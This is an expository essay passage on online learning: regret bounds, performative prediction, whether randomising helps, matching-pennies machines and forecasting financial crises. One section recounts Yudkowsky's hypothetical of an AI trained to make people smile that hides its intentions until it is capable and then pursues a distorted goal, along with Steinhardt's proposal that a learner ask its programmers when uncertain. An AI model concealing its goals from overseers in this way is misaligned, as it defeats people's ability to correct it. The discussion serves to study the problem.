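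Liu and colleagues prove that regret under the broader measure must grow in proportion to $T$ in the worst case unless the comparison strategy changes slowly and both it and the opponents have imperfect memories. Limiting memory to one round can still be insufficient, because players can record older events in their own moves. Sublinear regret is possible under the stronger condition that the influence of older events fades exponentially, but the general method relies on a routine for solving optimisation problems that may be intractable. A more practical method requires the opponents to change their strategies slowly too.

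### Can a public forecast be right if people react to it?

People often react to forecasts without meaning to make them fail. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it wrong, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a 1954 paper on election forecasts, replied that a correct public forecast can exist even though people react to it.

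Suppose 55% of voters would choose a candidate if the forecast were 50%. For each point above that, the candidate loses 0.4 points because some supporters think the race is safe and stay at home. If $p$ is the published forecast, the result is

$$g(p)=0.55-0.4\,(p-0.5).$$

A forecast of 55% is wrong because it leads to a result of 53%, but a forecast of about 53.6% comes true.

The general argument requires only that $g$ is continuous and that the forecast $p$ and the result $g(p)$ both lie between 0 and 1. At $p=0$ the result cannot be below the forecast, and at $p=1$ it cannot be above it. By continuity, $g(p)-p$ must therefore equal zero for some $p$ from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct. For several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem likewise shows that a correct forecast exists.

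When a forecast influences the outcome, more than one forecast may be correct. If depositors withdraw their money whenever they expect a bank to fail, whichever forecast they believe, failure or survival, can come true.

If the outcome does not respond continuously to the forecast, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose so many supporters of the predicted winner stay home that the other side always wins. Then neither "A will win" nor "B will win" can be right. Forecasting a probability does not help if voters respond only to whether it is above or below 50%. The same problem arises in Dawid's stream, where it rains exactly when the stated chance of rain is below one half.

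Vote shares cannot change continuously with the forecast, because votes are whole numbers. If voters change their minds at different forecasts, each jump is only one vote, and some forecast is right to within a vote. But if thousands of voters react to the same threshold, the result can jump by thousands of votes, and there may be no forecast that is close to right.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data. The 1954 arguments also give no efficient way to find a correct forecast when nobody knows $g$.

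### Stable and optimal predictors

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, turned the problem into one of machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Each model $\theta$ has its own distribution of data, $D(\theta)$, which arises when people use or react to that model. There are then two ways to define a good model:

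$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta),\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest loss when we judge each model on the data it produces.

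A lender's forecasts show the difference. Half the applicants are riskier and half are safer. If the lender forecast a 50% chance of default for everyone, 60% of the riskier half and 40% of the safer half would default. But the lender charges more interest when the forecast is higher, so each point above 50% adds 0.3 points to the default rate, and each point below 50% subtracts 0.3. This is the biased-coin example of Perdomo and colleagues with numbers filled in. The forecasts for the safer half mirror those in the table:

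| Forecast for the riskier half | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (ignores its own effect) | 63% | 0.2340 |
| 64.3% (stable) | 64.3% | 0.2296 |
| 75% (optimal) | 67.5% | 0.2250 |

The optimal forecast is 7.5 points too high, but it has the lowest error because it makes riskier borrowers default more often. This moves the default rate further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. "Optimal" here means only that the forecast minimizes the loss function, so a lender who cares about defaults needs a loss function that includes them.

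The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model on the latest data. If the lender does this, the forecast for riskier applicants goes from 60% to 63%, 63.9%, 64.2% and so on towards the stable value. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit, $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the model or the data. Each retraining then leaves at most a fraction $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ of the distance between any two starting models.

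In the election example, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal under squared error, so the condition requires a one-point change in the forecast to move the result by less than one point. It moves the result by 0.4 points, so a pollster who retrains by publishing the last result as the next forecast gets closer to the correct forecast of 53.6% each time. If it moved the result by 1.5 points, 52% would be a correct forecast, but retraining would not find it, because the forecasts would swing further from 52% each time, from 55% to 47.5%, 58.8%, 41.9% and 67.2%.

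Convergence can fail if any part of the condition is missing. The condition also rules out the common practice of acting when a forecast crosses a threshold. In Wisconsin public schools, for example, students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off may get extra help, so their actual chance of graduating jumps at the cut-off. A tiny change in a forecast can then have a large effect, and there may be no stable model.

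### Randomised forecasts

Perdomo's 2025 paper shows that a forecaster who may randomise can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even if reactions to the forecasts are discontinuous. The result allows forecasts to influence the outcomes but not the side information. The forecaster uses a form of online-to-batch conversion. It first runs a method such as defensive forecasting, which works even if the outcomes depend on the forecasts, and then picks one of its past rules at random for each new case.

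The resulting forecasts can pass many checks at once, such as being right on average for older patients, for smokers and for everyone with a forecast near 70%. With 16 checks and 10,000 rounds, Perdomo's bound guarantees an error below about 0.15 on every check with 99% probability. The bound is loose for a stream of this length, but it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, whatever the reactions to the forecasts are.

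Forecasts can pass such checks and still be poor. In Perdomo's example, an event happens with probability $p+0.01$ if the forecast $p$ is at most 0.5, and with probability $p-0.01$ if it is higher. No fixed forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who chooses at random between 0.5 and a very slightly higher number is right on average and passes every check that varies continuously with the forecast, but the average squared error is about 0.25, close to the worst possible. If the forecaster always said 0, the event would happen 1% of the time and the error would be 0.01. An observer who saw only the calibrated forecasts and the outcomes might conclude that the event was as unpredictable as a coin toss.

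Ordinary regret is the right measure for stability. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that for any algorithm with low ordinary regret, picking at random from all the models it has used gives a mixture that is approximately stable, however people respond. The mixture's error is the regret per round. Regret compares the algorithm with each alternative on the data that the algorithm's own models produced. The definition of stability requires this comparison, but it is misleading about optimality. If the experts are forecasting models, Hedge's bound of 118 means that, apart from sampling error, no single expert would do more than 1.2 percentage points better on the data the mixture produces. An expert might still do far better on the data that would follow from using it alone.

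Randomising also avoids a computational obstacle. When reactions are strong but continuous, a single stable model exists under mild conditions. However, Ioannis Anagnostides and colleagues showed that finding it can be PPAD-hard, so there is probably no efficient method.

The remaining problem is the number of models people must react to. A social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method that needs only about $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ releases, ignoring smaller factors, for a model with $d$ adjustable numbers and an error of $\epsilon$. For ten numbers and an error of 0.01, this expression is about 46, while the low-regret method needs roughly 10,000 releases for a general convex loss. If reactions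 are weak enough to meet the retraining condition, or are exactly at its limit, the average of the models in the new method's mixture is also stable, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose among them at random.

### Sources with aims of their own

Voters who stay at home are not thinking about the forecaster, but other people respond deliberately because they want something from it. A loan applicant wants the loan whether or not the bank's predictions are accurate, while an adversary wants the predictions to fail.

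Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a reported score of at least 60, and applicants with a true score of 60 or more usually repay. Each applicant can raise their reported score by up to 10 points without becoming more likely to repay, for example by closing some credit lines. Applicants with true scores from 50 to 59 then raise their reported scores to 60, and the bank lends to people who will probably default.

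A bank that understands what applicants want can move the cut-off to 70. Applicants with true scores from 60 to 69 will inflate their scores to 70, and those below 60 cannot reach it. The bank now accepts exactly the people it meant to, although some of them have to make an effort to look better than they are. The new cut-off would fail against an adversary with the same powers, because applicants who deserve loans would keep their scores below 70 just to make the bank wrong.

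Perdomo and colleagues show that this kind of problem, called strategic classification, is a special case of performative prediction. The bank's best cut-off is an optimal predictor because it accounts for the reaction in advance. Repeated retraining adjusts only to the last round of changes.

A source with its own aims may benefit when the predictor succeeds. A café that needs fresh bread every Monday gains if its bakery learns the pattern, so it has a reason to order regularly, whereas an adversary would order at random. In *Learning from an unknown environment*, Muthukumar (2020) studies repeated games in which a selfish but not malicious agent produces the data, and finds that the agent does better by revealing information to the learner than by hiding it. A predictor that treats every such source as an adversary guards against deception that the source has no reason to attempt.

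To benefit from the difference, the predictor has to know what the source wants and what it can do. If applicants in the bank example cannot change their scores, the cut-off of 70 turns away everyone with a true score from 60 to 69. If they can raise their scores by 20 points instead of 10, the same cut-off lets in everyone with a true score of 50 or more, just as the old cut-off did when they could raise them by 10.

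## Is it reasonable to plan for an adversary?

Planning for an adversary makes sense when someone is trying to make the predictor fail, or when nobody knows enough about the data to rule out a stream that would make it fail. Planning for an adversary wastes information when there is good reason to trust a pattern in the data. People who accept the same theorems still disagree about how common each situation is and whether regret measures anything important.

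### Does randomising help on ordinary data?

Yudkowsky (2008) argues in a blog post that randomised weighted majority looks better than the deterministic version only because of what its proof assumes. The randomised version's bound multiplies the best expert's mistakes by 1.39, compared with 2.41 for the deterministic version. But the proof lets the environment depend on everything about the predictor except its coin tosses. Giving the environment the tosses too would break the better bound without changing how the predictor guesses, so Yudkowsky concludes that randomising never made the guesses any cleverer.

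A smaller upper bound does not prove that an algorithm is better. An algorithm guaranteed to make at most 1,000 errors may make fewer in practice than one guaranteed to make at most 100. Yudkowsky therefore predicts that the deterministic version will do better on real data if some of the experts are right more than half the time.

We can test this with some arithmetic. Let $F$ be the share of the experts' total weight behind the wrong answer in a round. The deterministic rule errs exactly when $F$ is above one half, and the randomised rule errs with probability $F$. Over 10,000 rounds with 16 experts, this gives:

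| Share of the weight that is wrong | Mistakes, deterministic | Expected mistakes, randomised | Mistakes by the best expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 in every round | 0 | 3,000 | about 2,300 |
| 0.51 in every round | 10,000 | 5,100 | about 4,200 |
| 0.4 in half the rounds, 0.6 in the others | 5,000 | 5,000 | about 4,200 |
| 0.3 in 70% of rounds, 0.7 in the others | 3,000 | 4,200 | about 3,500 |

The last column follows from the weights. Halving the weight of the wrong experts multiplies the total by $1-F/2$. The best of 16 experts always holds between one sixteenth of the total and all of it, so the total determines that expert's number of mistakes to within four.

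When $F$ is always 0.3, the experts take turns being wrong and the majority is always right, so the deterministic rule beats every expert. The last row matches Yudkowsky's example of a random mix of cards in which 70% are blue. Always betting on blue wins 70% of the time, while betting on blue only 70% of the time wins 58%.

When $F$ is always 0.51, the deterministic rule is wrong in every round even though the best expert is right about 58% of the time. Yudkowsky's condition that some experts do better than a coin flip is therefore not enough. Compared with the randomised rule, the deterministic rule makes $F$ fewer mistakes in each round where the majority is right and $1-F$ more in each round where the majority is wrong. It does better overall if the total reduction is larger than the total increase. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that the deterministic rule then satisfies the 1.39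 bound too.

Another commenter simulated experts whose errors were independent, and the randomised rule did worse on average, as Yudkowsky predicted. This is expected, because if 16 independent experts are each wrong 30% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only 5% of the time, while an expert chosen at random is still wrong 30% of the time. The same commenter found that weighted majority also did poorly on such data, because it ends up giving all the weight to one expert and so loses the benefit of the vote. The best weight for an expert who is right with probability $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which gives an expert who is right 70% of the time about twice the vote of one who is right 60% of the time.

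The simulation supports Yudkowsky's prediction only for the kind of data it used. Real experts often read the same news and use similar models, so they tend to be wrong at the same time.

### Bad luck without an enemy

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson commented on the post that Yudkowsky was right about average performance. If we know the probability distribution of the data, randomising cannot help, because a randomised strategy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and at least one of them must do as well as the mixture's average.

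Without a known distribution, randomising can help a great deal. In Aaronson's example, exactly a quarter of the bits in a string are ones, all in the left half or all in the right half, and the task is to find out which half. With 10,000 bits, every deterministic method must check 2,501 bits of some string, because the bits it checks could all be zeros until it has ruled out one half. A method that checks random positions finds a one after four checks on average, whatever the string.

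One commenter objected that this compares a worst case with an average. If the string is itself random, a deterministic method that alternates between the halves also needs only about four looks. Aaronson answered that computer scientists want a method that works without assumptions about how the strings arise. Yudkowsky replied that once you know your probability distribution, you should work with that instead of assuming the worst. Aaronson called this "an enormous 'once'", since programmers usually have little idea what inputs their programs will receive.

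Sorting shows why planning for an adversary matters even if nobody is hostile. Quicksort picks one item from a list, divides the others into those that belong before it and those that belong after it, and then sorts each part the same way. If it always picks the first item, a shuffled list of 10,000 items takes about 156,000 comparisons on average, but a list that is already in order takes 50 million. People often sort lists that are already in order, and picking the item at random avoids the problem.

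A simple method often has a simple worst case, and simple inputs are common, so an ordinary coincidence is enough to trigger the worst case. If the method is randomised, triggering it takes very bad luck or someone who can predict the random numbers.

A later commenter extended the argument to mathematics. Suppose we want to estimate what share of the numbers up to a million are prime, and can check only some of them. If we check every tenth number (10, 20, 30 and so on), we find no primes, although the true share is 7.8%. A random sample of 10,000 numbers would usually give an answer within about half a percentage point. Nobody arranged the primes to mislead us, and the commenter concluded that if even mathematics counts as an "adversarial telepath", the term has lost its meaning.

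Yudkowsky answers that an environment too structured to treat as random probably has structure worth exploiting. He quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who thought that for every randomised method there is a better one that does not randomise "but requires more thought". For example, anyone who notices that multiples of ten are never prime can also work out that primes other than 2 and 5 end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and then needs to check only numbers with those endings. But the random sample works even for someone who has noticed no pattern.

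Randomising can help even when everyone wants the same thing. Suppose two copies of a program must choose different printers without communicating. If they are deterministic and have the same information, they always choose the same printer. If each tosses its own coin, they succeed half the time.

### A guarantee without i.i.d. data

*A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (Steinhardt, 2014) uses online learning to answer the charge that only Bayesian methods can avoid strong assumptions about the data. In the main example, a gambler sees how other people bet on each horse race before placing a bet. After enough races, the gambler is sure to do almost as well as the best of them, even if there are a billion of them and their results are related in complicated ways. With Hedge, the expected regret over 10,000 races is at most 322 with a billion other bettors and at most 118 with 16.

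A commenter objected that we care about the expected result, not the result against an adversary. Steinhardt replied, "Expectation with respect to what distribution?" Another commenter gave an example much like the alternating losses on which follow the leader does badly. Two horses win alternate races, and one expert always bets on the first horse while the other always bets on the second. Follow the leader, with a coin toss for ties, picks 25% of the winners, while tossing a coin every time picks 50%. Randomised weighted majority picks 42% if it halves an expert's weight after each mistake, and close to 50% with a gentler penalty. Few real races follow this pattern, but the example involves no adversary.

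Even with this guarantee, we need assumptions about structure to choose the experts. If we instead include one expert for every possible sequence of 10,000 binary outcomes, one of them is certain to be perfect, but Hedge's bound for these $2^{10{,}000}$ experts is 5,887 mistakes, more than the 5,000 we would expect from tossing a coin. Steinhardt agreed with a commenter who raised this problem. The guarantee still holds for dependent and even adversarial data, and does not require any expert's model to be true.

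Another commenter worried that such methods fail to use useful knowledge that is hard to build into them. For example, a doctor may know a lot about how a disease usually develops without being able to write it down as a list of prediction rules. Steinhardt replied that Bayesian methods have the same problem, since some knowledge is easier to state as a limit on what can happen than as a probability distribution.

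Another reply to Steinhardt is that data can change without an adversary changing it. People may stop clicking on adverts for a toy because it has gone out of fashion, and they would have stopped whatever algorithm the website used. If nobody is reacting to the predictor, forecasting is a statistical problem, and the natural approach is to model how fashions change. On this view, the adversarial version belongs to game theory and has little to do with the merits of Bayesian or other statistical methods.

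This is a good argument for using a model of fashion when one is available, but it doesn't undermine the guarantee, which also holds in an indifferent world. Some sources also react without being hostile. Koolen (2026), in *Machine Learning Theory 2026*, gives the example of a company that learns from its data that shoppers will want flower-print shirts next spring. It makes huge numbers of them and earns a large profit, but the following spring hardly anyone buys one. The company changed what people wanted by filling the shops with flower prints. An i.i.d. model misses this effect, and so does a model of fashion that leaves out the company's influence.

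### A system that behaves well until its context changes

Yudkowsky's main reply to Steinhardt's essay was that Bayesianism is a general account of sound reasoning, not a set of methods, so any method that works should have a Bayesian explanation. He also raised an objection about AI safety. Suppose people train an AI system to make humans smile, and for years it does so by making them happy. When it becomes capable enough, it covers the universe with tiny smiling faces instead, and it may have hidden its intentions until then. Yudkowsky called this the context change problem and doubted that any guarantee based on past good behaviour could deal with it.

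Steinhardt thought this was a poor test because nobody can check whether a method solves it without relying heavily on vague arguments. He also expected a system about as capable as a person to cope with a change of context, but another commenter pointed out that people often fail to do this.

Steinhardt nevertheless sketched an answer. The system would use online learning with one additional action, asking the programmers. Asking would always incur a small loss, such as 0.001, so the system would ask whenever it was seriously uncertain but would eventually learn to act alone. He noted that the method would also need some way to limit the regret of the other actions. Yudkowsky similarly suggested a Bayesian system that learns what people want and asks them when its models disagree.

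The penalty for asking is small, at 0.001 a question or 10 for all 10,000 rounds. The difficulty is that a long run of good results gives the system a reason to stop asking, and in Yudkowsky's story those results are misleading.

Regret is also a poor measure of this danger. Hedge's bound assumes that the loss in each round is at most 1. If a single decision can do as much harm as a million ordinary mistakes, the bound grows to the equivalent of 118 million ordinary mistakes. And if every expert recommends the disastrous action, the regret for taking it is zero.

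Steinhardt argued more broadly that nobody can solve the problem without assumptions. If anything could happen, moving a speck of dust might destroy the universe. Assuming that a computer program of limited length determines the consequences of our actions does not help much, because for every program that fits the past, a slightly longer one also fits but makes the next action catastrophic. A Bayesian gives the longer program a low probability, but Steinhardt says that this ignores the problem and distracts from the question of which assumptions we should be willing to make. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that a low probability is at least a reason to act, but neither approach offers a guarantee on this point.

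### Is a guarantee just another assumption?

Some statisticians dislike any talk of guarantees. They argue that guarantees follow from assumptions, so people who claim that their method has a guarantee and a rival's does not are admitting that they have made an additional assumption.

The usual answer is that some guarantees can be proved by counting, without assuming anything about how the data arise. For example, if one of 16 experts is perfect, the halving algorithm makes at most four mistakes on every sequence of outcomes.

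These bounds hold for every sequence, even the worst one an opponent could find, so they don't depend on a hidden assumption of randomness. A bound that held only for most sequences would in effect be a statement about random ones, since nearly all long sequences look random.

The guarantees do have conditions, as the sceptic says. The halving algorithm's guarantee requires an expert that never makes a mistake. Hedge doesn't need one, but its losses must lie between 0 and 1, it must see every expert's loss after each round, and the adversary must not see its random choice before setting that round's losses. Hedge's conditions concern the rules of the game rather than the data, and a user can often check them before the first round.

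Still, as Steinhardt explains, low regret guarantees good predictions only if at least one model in the comparison class predicts well. The method will then do almost as well as that model. The corresponding Bayesian guarantee is that no other method does better on average if the data come from the forecaster's prior distribution. Both guarantees depend on an assumption about the world. The assumption that one model will predict well is usually easier to understand than a prior over whole streams, and it can be true even when every available model is false.

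### Is regret the right yardstick?

The econometrician Francis Diebold raised a different doubt when discussing a study that used online learning to forecast financial crises. A statistician can calculate expected loss in advance but can't calculate a predictor's regret until all the outcomes are known.

The statistician can say something about performance in advance only by choosing a probability distribution for the data, and that choice needs a basis. The online learner's exact regret is unknown before the first round, but it is guaranteed to be at most 118 on every stream. The learner still has to choose whom to compete with. Before the financial crisis of 2008, many economists relied on models that gave such a crisis a low probability, which is a reason not to rely entirely on one model.

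Diebold also observed that the methods are not new, because econometricians have long averaged forecasts with weights that change over time. Many of the formulas are indeed old, but online learning uses them for a different reason. An econometrician usually derives the weights from a model of how the best forecaster changes, whereas an online learner chooses them so that the regret bound holds however the forecasters' performance changes.

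Defenders of regret accept that it has limits. If a quantity such as a price level can grow without bound, so can the loss in a single round, which makes a worst-case bound useless. They also accept that someone with real confidence in a model should use that model.

A more basic objection is that low regret means little if the comparison is a poor one. In *Should Have Known Better* (2026), Benjamin Recht describes a game in which one player writes down a sequence of reds and blues and the other guesses them one by one. Someone who knew the whole sequence could guess every colour correctly, but the usual definition of regret compares the guesser with someone who knows the sequence and must name the same colour every time. If there are 5,000 of each colour, that person gets 5,000 right. Someone who guesses at random also gets 5,000 right on average, and so has no regret on average. Recht finds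 it strange to compare a guesser who lacks information but can choose freely with someone who has the information but can barely use it.

The weakness here is the comparison class, which a user can change. If we add two experts who alternate between red and blue, one starting with each colour, the class has four members and Hedge's bound is 83. On an alternating sequence, Hedge makes at most 83 mistakes on average, instead of about 5,000. Perdomo and Recht themselves write that online algorithms are useful only "when compared to meaningful baselines".

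Recht fully accepts regret as a measure for slot machines whose payouts are i.i.d. Someone who knew the machines' average payouts would do best by always playing the machine with the highest average, so comparing against the best fixed choice means comparing against the best possible strategy. The same applies to a trial of two medical treatments, where regret measures the harm from giving patients the worse treatment while doctors are still finding out which one it is.

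In *Arbitrary Geometry* (2026), Recht doubts that regret against an adversary is useful on its own but values it as a tool for proving other results. One of these is online-to-batch conversion, which turns a regret bound into a statement about new i.i.d. data. A similar argument shows that gradient descent, a method that improves a solution in small steps, works when each step uses only a random sample of the data.

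The third of Recht's examples is about repeated games in which one player's loss is the other's gain. If both players have low regret, they approach an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither has a reason to change. The proof is short. Let $\ell(x,y)$ be player 1's loss, between 0 and 1, when the players use strategies $x$ and $y$. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be their average strategies over the game, $\bar\ell$ the average loss, and $\epsilon$ a bound on each player's regret per round:

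1. Player 1 does almost as well as with the best fixed strategy, so $\bar\ell\le\min_x\ell(x,\bar y)+\epsilon$.
2. Player 2 wants the loss to be high and also does almost as well as with the best fixed strategy, so $\bar\ell\ge\max_y\ell(\bar x,y)-\epsilon$.
3. Together, these give

$$\max_y\ell(\bar x,y)\le\min_x\ell(x,\bar y)+2\epsilon.$$

So if the players use $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, neither can gain more than $2\epsilon$ by changing strategy. If both have 16 options and use Hedge for 10,000 rounds, $2\epsilon$ is about 0.024. Modern poker programs rely on this result. The comparison with a fixed strategy, which looked odd in the guessing game, is appropriate here because an equilibrium is defined by what a player could gain by switching strategies.

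Recht is most sceptical about forecasting. In *Calibrated Games* (2026), he says that he and Perdomo could reduce every measure of forecasting skill they found to some form of calibration. A forecaster who knows the measure in advance can then score well in sports, weather or elections by correcting past errors, without knowing the subject. He tells readers to remember this when someone boasts of a record in prediction markets. The warning applies most clearly to calibration scores. A forecaster needs more than correction of past errors to beat a well-informed rival on squared error or to make money from other traders.

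*Introduction to Online Nonstochastic Control* (2026), a talk on controlling machines and other systems that change over time, defends regret as a practical goal. It notes that engineers have traditionally had to plan for either average disturbances or the worst ones. A drone designed for average wind may crash in a storm, while one designed for the worst storm may fly too cautiously on a calm day. A controller with low regret does nearly as well as the best controller in a chosen class, whatever weather occurs. This answers Recht's objection only if the class contains a controller that flies well.

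### Opponent, proof device or insurance

The word "adversary" does three different jobs in these arguments, and an objection to one of them often leaves the others untouched.

Sometimes the adversary is a real person, and nobody in these disputes denies that randomising is then sensible. Yudkowsky gives rock-paper-scissors and cryptography as examples. In practice, an attacker can read a program's published code but cannot read a secret starting value that the user's computer generates after the attacker has chosen the data. The attacker can therefore predict the program's strategy but not the output of its random number generator, although one complaint is that this makes no sense because the generator is also a program.

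A proof that uses an adversary does not assume that a hostile opponent exists. The result about equilibria holds whether or not nature is malicious, and so does the theorem that the worst adversary does no more harm than the worst random process.

The disagreement is about the third job, insurance against changes that nobody has modelled. In the table above, randomising adds 1,200 mistakes when the experts' majority is right 70% of the time, and prevents 4,900 when a bare majority is always wrong. If these were the only two possibilities, randomising would reduce the expected number of mistakes whenever the second had more than about a 20% chance of occurring. Someone who can estimate that chance is already working from a probability distribution, as Yudkowsky recommends. Aaronson argues that people often can't make such an estimate.

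How much protection against an adversary is worthwhile also depends on the user. Recht notes in *You Play to Win the Game* that imagining a more powerful opponent leads to more cautious decisions. Predictors that do well on both random and adversarial data give up less performance for this protection when the data turn out to be easy.

Hedge's guarantee does not help if a change in the economy leaves all 16 experts predicting no better than a coin flip. Someone who fears a particular change can add an expert who would predict well after it. Over 10,000 rounds, a seventeenth expert raises Hedge's regret bound only from 118 to 119.

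## What have tests on people, markets and language models shown?

People who are trying to be unpredictable are much easier to predict than the adversary in the theorems. Researchers have measured this since the 1950s with the game of matching pennies, in which two players secretly choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who tosses a coin in every round wins half the time on average, whatever the opponent does, but people who choose for themselves usually lose to a simple machine.

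### Machines that play matching pennies

David Hagelbarger of Bell Laboratories built the first such machine. His paper *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* presents it as a step towards computers that adjust to changing surroundings. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that the machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, or 53.3%. If its opponents had chosen by tossing coins, it would have won about 4,900, and luck would rarely have moved that number by more than 100.

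Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, set out the rules. The machine distinguishes eight situations, according to whether it won the play before last, whether it then repeated its choice, and whether it won the last play. For each situation it stores two things:

- A counter between −3 and 3 goes up by one whenever repeating the last choice would have won, and down by one whenever changing it would have won. The sign of the counter gives the recommended move.
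- A short record shows how many of the last two plays in this situation the machine won. After two wins it follows the recommendation, after one it does so with probability 3/4, and after none it chooses at random.

These rules exploit people's habits, such as changing sides after a loss. The limits on the counter let the machine stop relying on a player's old habit after a few plays. The random choices protect it from someone who has worked out the recommendations, because two losses in a situation are enough to make its next move there unpredictable.

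Claude Shannon, also at Bell Laboratories, built a simpler machine with about half as many relays, the electric switches that served as memory. It recorded what the person did in each situation. If the person had done the same thing the last two times a situation came up, the machine predicted they would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random. When the two machines played each other for several thousand games, Shannon's won by a ratio of about 55 to 45.

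Breazu and colleagues simulated this match and got a similar result, with Shannon's machine winning 113 to 87 on average in games of 200 plays. They then wrote a program that searches earlier play for the longest sequence matching the latest moves. It beat both old machines by about the same margin. A machine that beats people can therefore still be predictable enough for an opponent with a longer memory to exploit.

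Hedge limits how much such an opponent can gain. Satat's *Mind Reader* combines 26 experts. Some are versions of the two 1950s rules with different memory lengths, and the others look for a favourite key or a repeated pattern. The program weights the experts as Hedge does and then makes a random choice. With Satat's learning rate, the proof of Hedge's bound guarantees that the program makes on average at most about 43 more mistakes than the best expert in a game of up to 999 rounds, even if the opponent knows the code. When a computer pressed the keys at random, the program was wrong half the time, as expected.

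### How predictable are people?

Tian and colleagues tested a program based on a theory of how people reason about each other. A level-0 player expects the opponent to repeat the last choice. A level-1 player expects the opponent to reason at level 0 and responds to that, and so on. With two choices, the moves repeat after four levels. The program uses Bayes' rule to estimate the player's current level and how wins and losses change it.

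Thirty volunteers each played two games of 150 rounds in random order, one against this program and one against a program that chose at random. They did not know that the programs differed. The program that modelled its opponents beat 27 of the 30 volunteers. If every game had been an even contest, the probability of 27 or more wins would have been about four in a million. The program that chose at random came out roughly even. Choosing at random is the safest strategy against an adversary, but against these volunteers it missed all the gains that the other program made.

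Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, ran a similar test with 52 students, who each played 300 rounds and earned money for wins and draws. The program beat more than 95% of them. Its larger version has ten models, each of which predicts the next move from a different number of previous moves, from one to ten. It uses whichever model did best over the last ten rounds, so it is a form of follow the leader with a short memory.

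Eleven students played against this version, and Wang and colleagues also calculated how each model would have scored on the same moves. A score here is the number of wins minus the number of losses:

| Way of playing | Average score in 300 rounds |
|---|---|
| One of the ten models, picked at random | 29.3 |
| The actual program | 35.6 |
| The four-move model against everyone | 47.7 |
| The best model for each player, chosen in hindsight | 57.1 |

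Switching between models did better than picking one at random, but worse than using the four-move model throughout. If a loss counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2, the program's regret against each player's best model averages about 11. Hedge guarantees a regret of at most 19 for ten models and 300 rounds. Some of the program's regret is due to luck rather than missed patterns, because the luckiest of ten models guessing independently at random would score about 22 on average.

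The students' weakness was mostly in the order of their moves. On average they chose rock 107 times, paper 96 times and scissors 97 times, so a computer that always played paper would have won only about 10 more rounds than it lost. Researchers look for habits such as repeating a move after a win and changing it after a loss. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* describes an experiment in which changing the rewards affected how often people repeated a winning move but not how often they changed a losing one.

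These players had a reason to be unpredictable and still failed, so assuming some structure in unaided human choices will usually improve prediction. This does not hold for an opponent with a computer, such as a spammer, who can generate random numbers or run a copy of the filter and test thousands of messages before sending one.

Methods with worst-case guarantees may not do best on human data. The thesis *Combining the normal hedge algorithm with weighted trees for predicting binary sequences* tested a method based on NormalHedge, a relative of Hedge. The method had less regret than Hedge on artificial sequences. On sequences collected earlier, it beat an existing program called Mindreader on some but did worse overall. Using NormalHedge to combine the two gave worse results than either alone, which a regret bound does not rule out.

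### Forecasting financial crises

Economic data are harder to learn from because the events that matter, such as financial crises, are rare. In *Answering the Queen*, Fouliard, Howell and Rey (2021) combined many models' forecasts of such crises, using online-learning rules similar to Hedge.

*Answering the Queen* reports that the combined forecast predicted systemic crises twelve quarters ahead on data the models had not been fitted to. It reports a high signal-to-noise ratio, which means that warnings were much more common before crises than at other times.

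An early version of the study used final, revised economic figures that forecasters would not have had at the time. The authors later repeated the analysis for France with the figures available at each date. Diebold, who discussed the study at two conferences, wrote in *Machine Learning for Financial Crises* (2019) that the change weakened the results somewhat but that they largely held up.

The regret guarantee can explain little of this success. Suppose that 16 models predict every quarter for 30 years whether a crisis will begin within the next three years. Over these 120 rounds, Hedge's bound allows the combined forecast about 13 more mistakes than the best model makes. If the country has one crisis in that time, a forecaster who never gives a warning makes only 12 mistakes. The combined forecast could therefore do worse than that forecaster and still satisfy the bound, even if one of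 the models were perfect.

The delay weakens the guarantee further, because nobody can fully score a forecast about the next three years until those years have passed. One solution is to run twelve copies of Hedge in rotation, so that each copy receives the results of its earlier forecasts before it makes the next one. Each copy then has only ten rounds and a bound of 3.7 mistakes, so the total bound for all twelve is about 45.

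Good forecasts on so short a stream must come mainly from models that capture something lasting about crises. The signal-to-noise ratio measures the models and the weights together, so isolating the contribution of the changing weights requires scoring a simple average of the same models, and each model alone, over the same quarters.

### Does randomising matter on real data?

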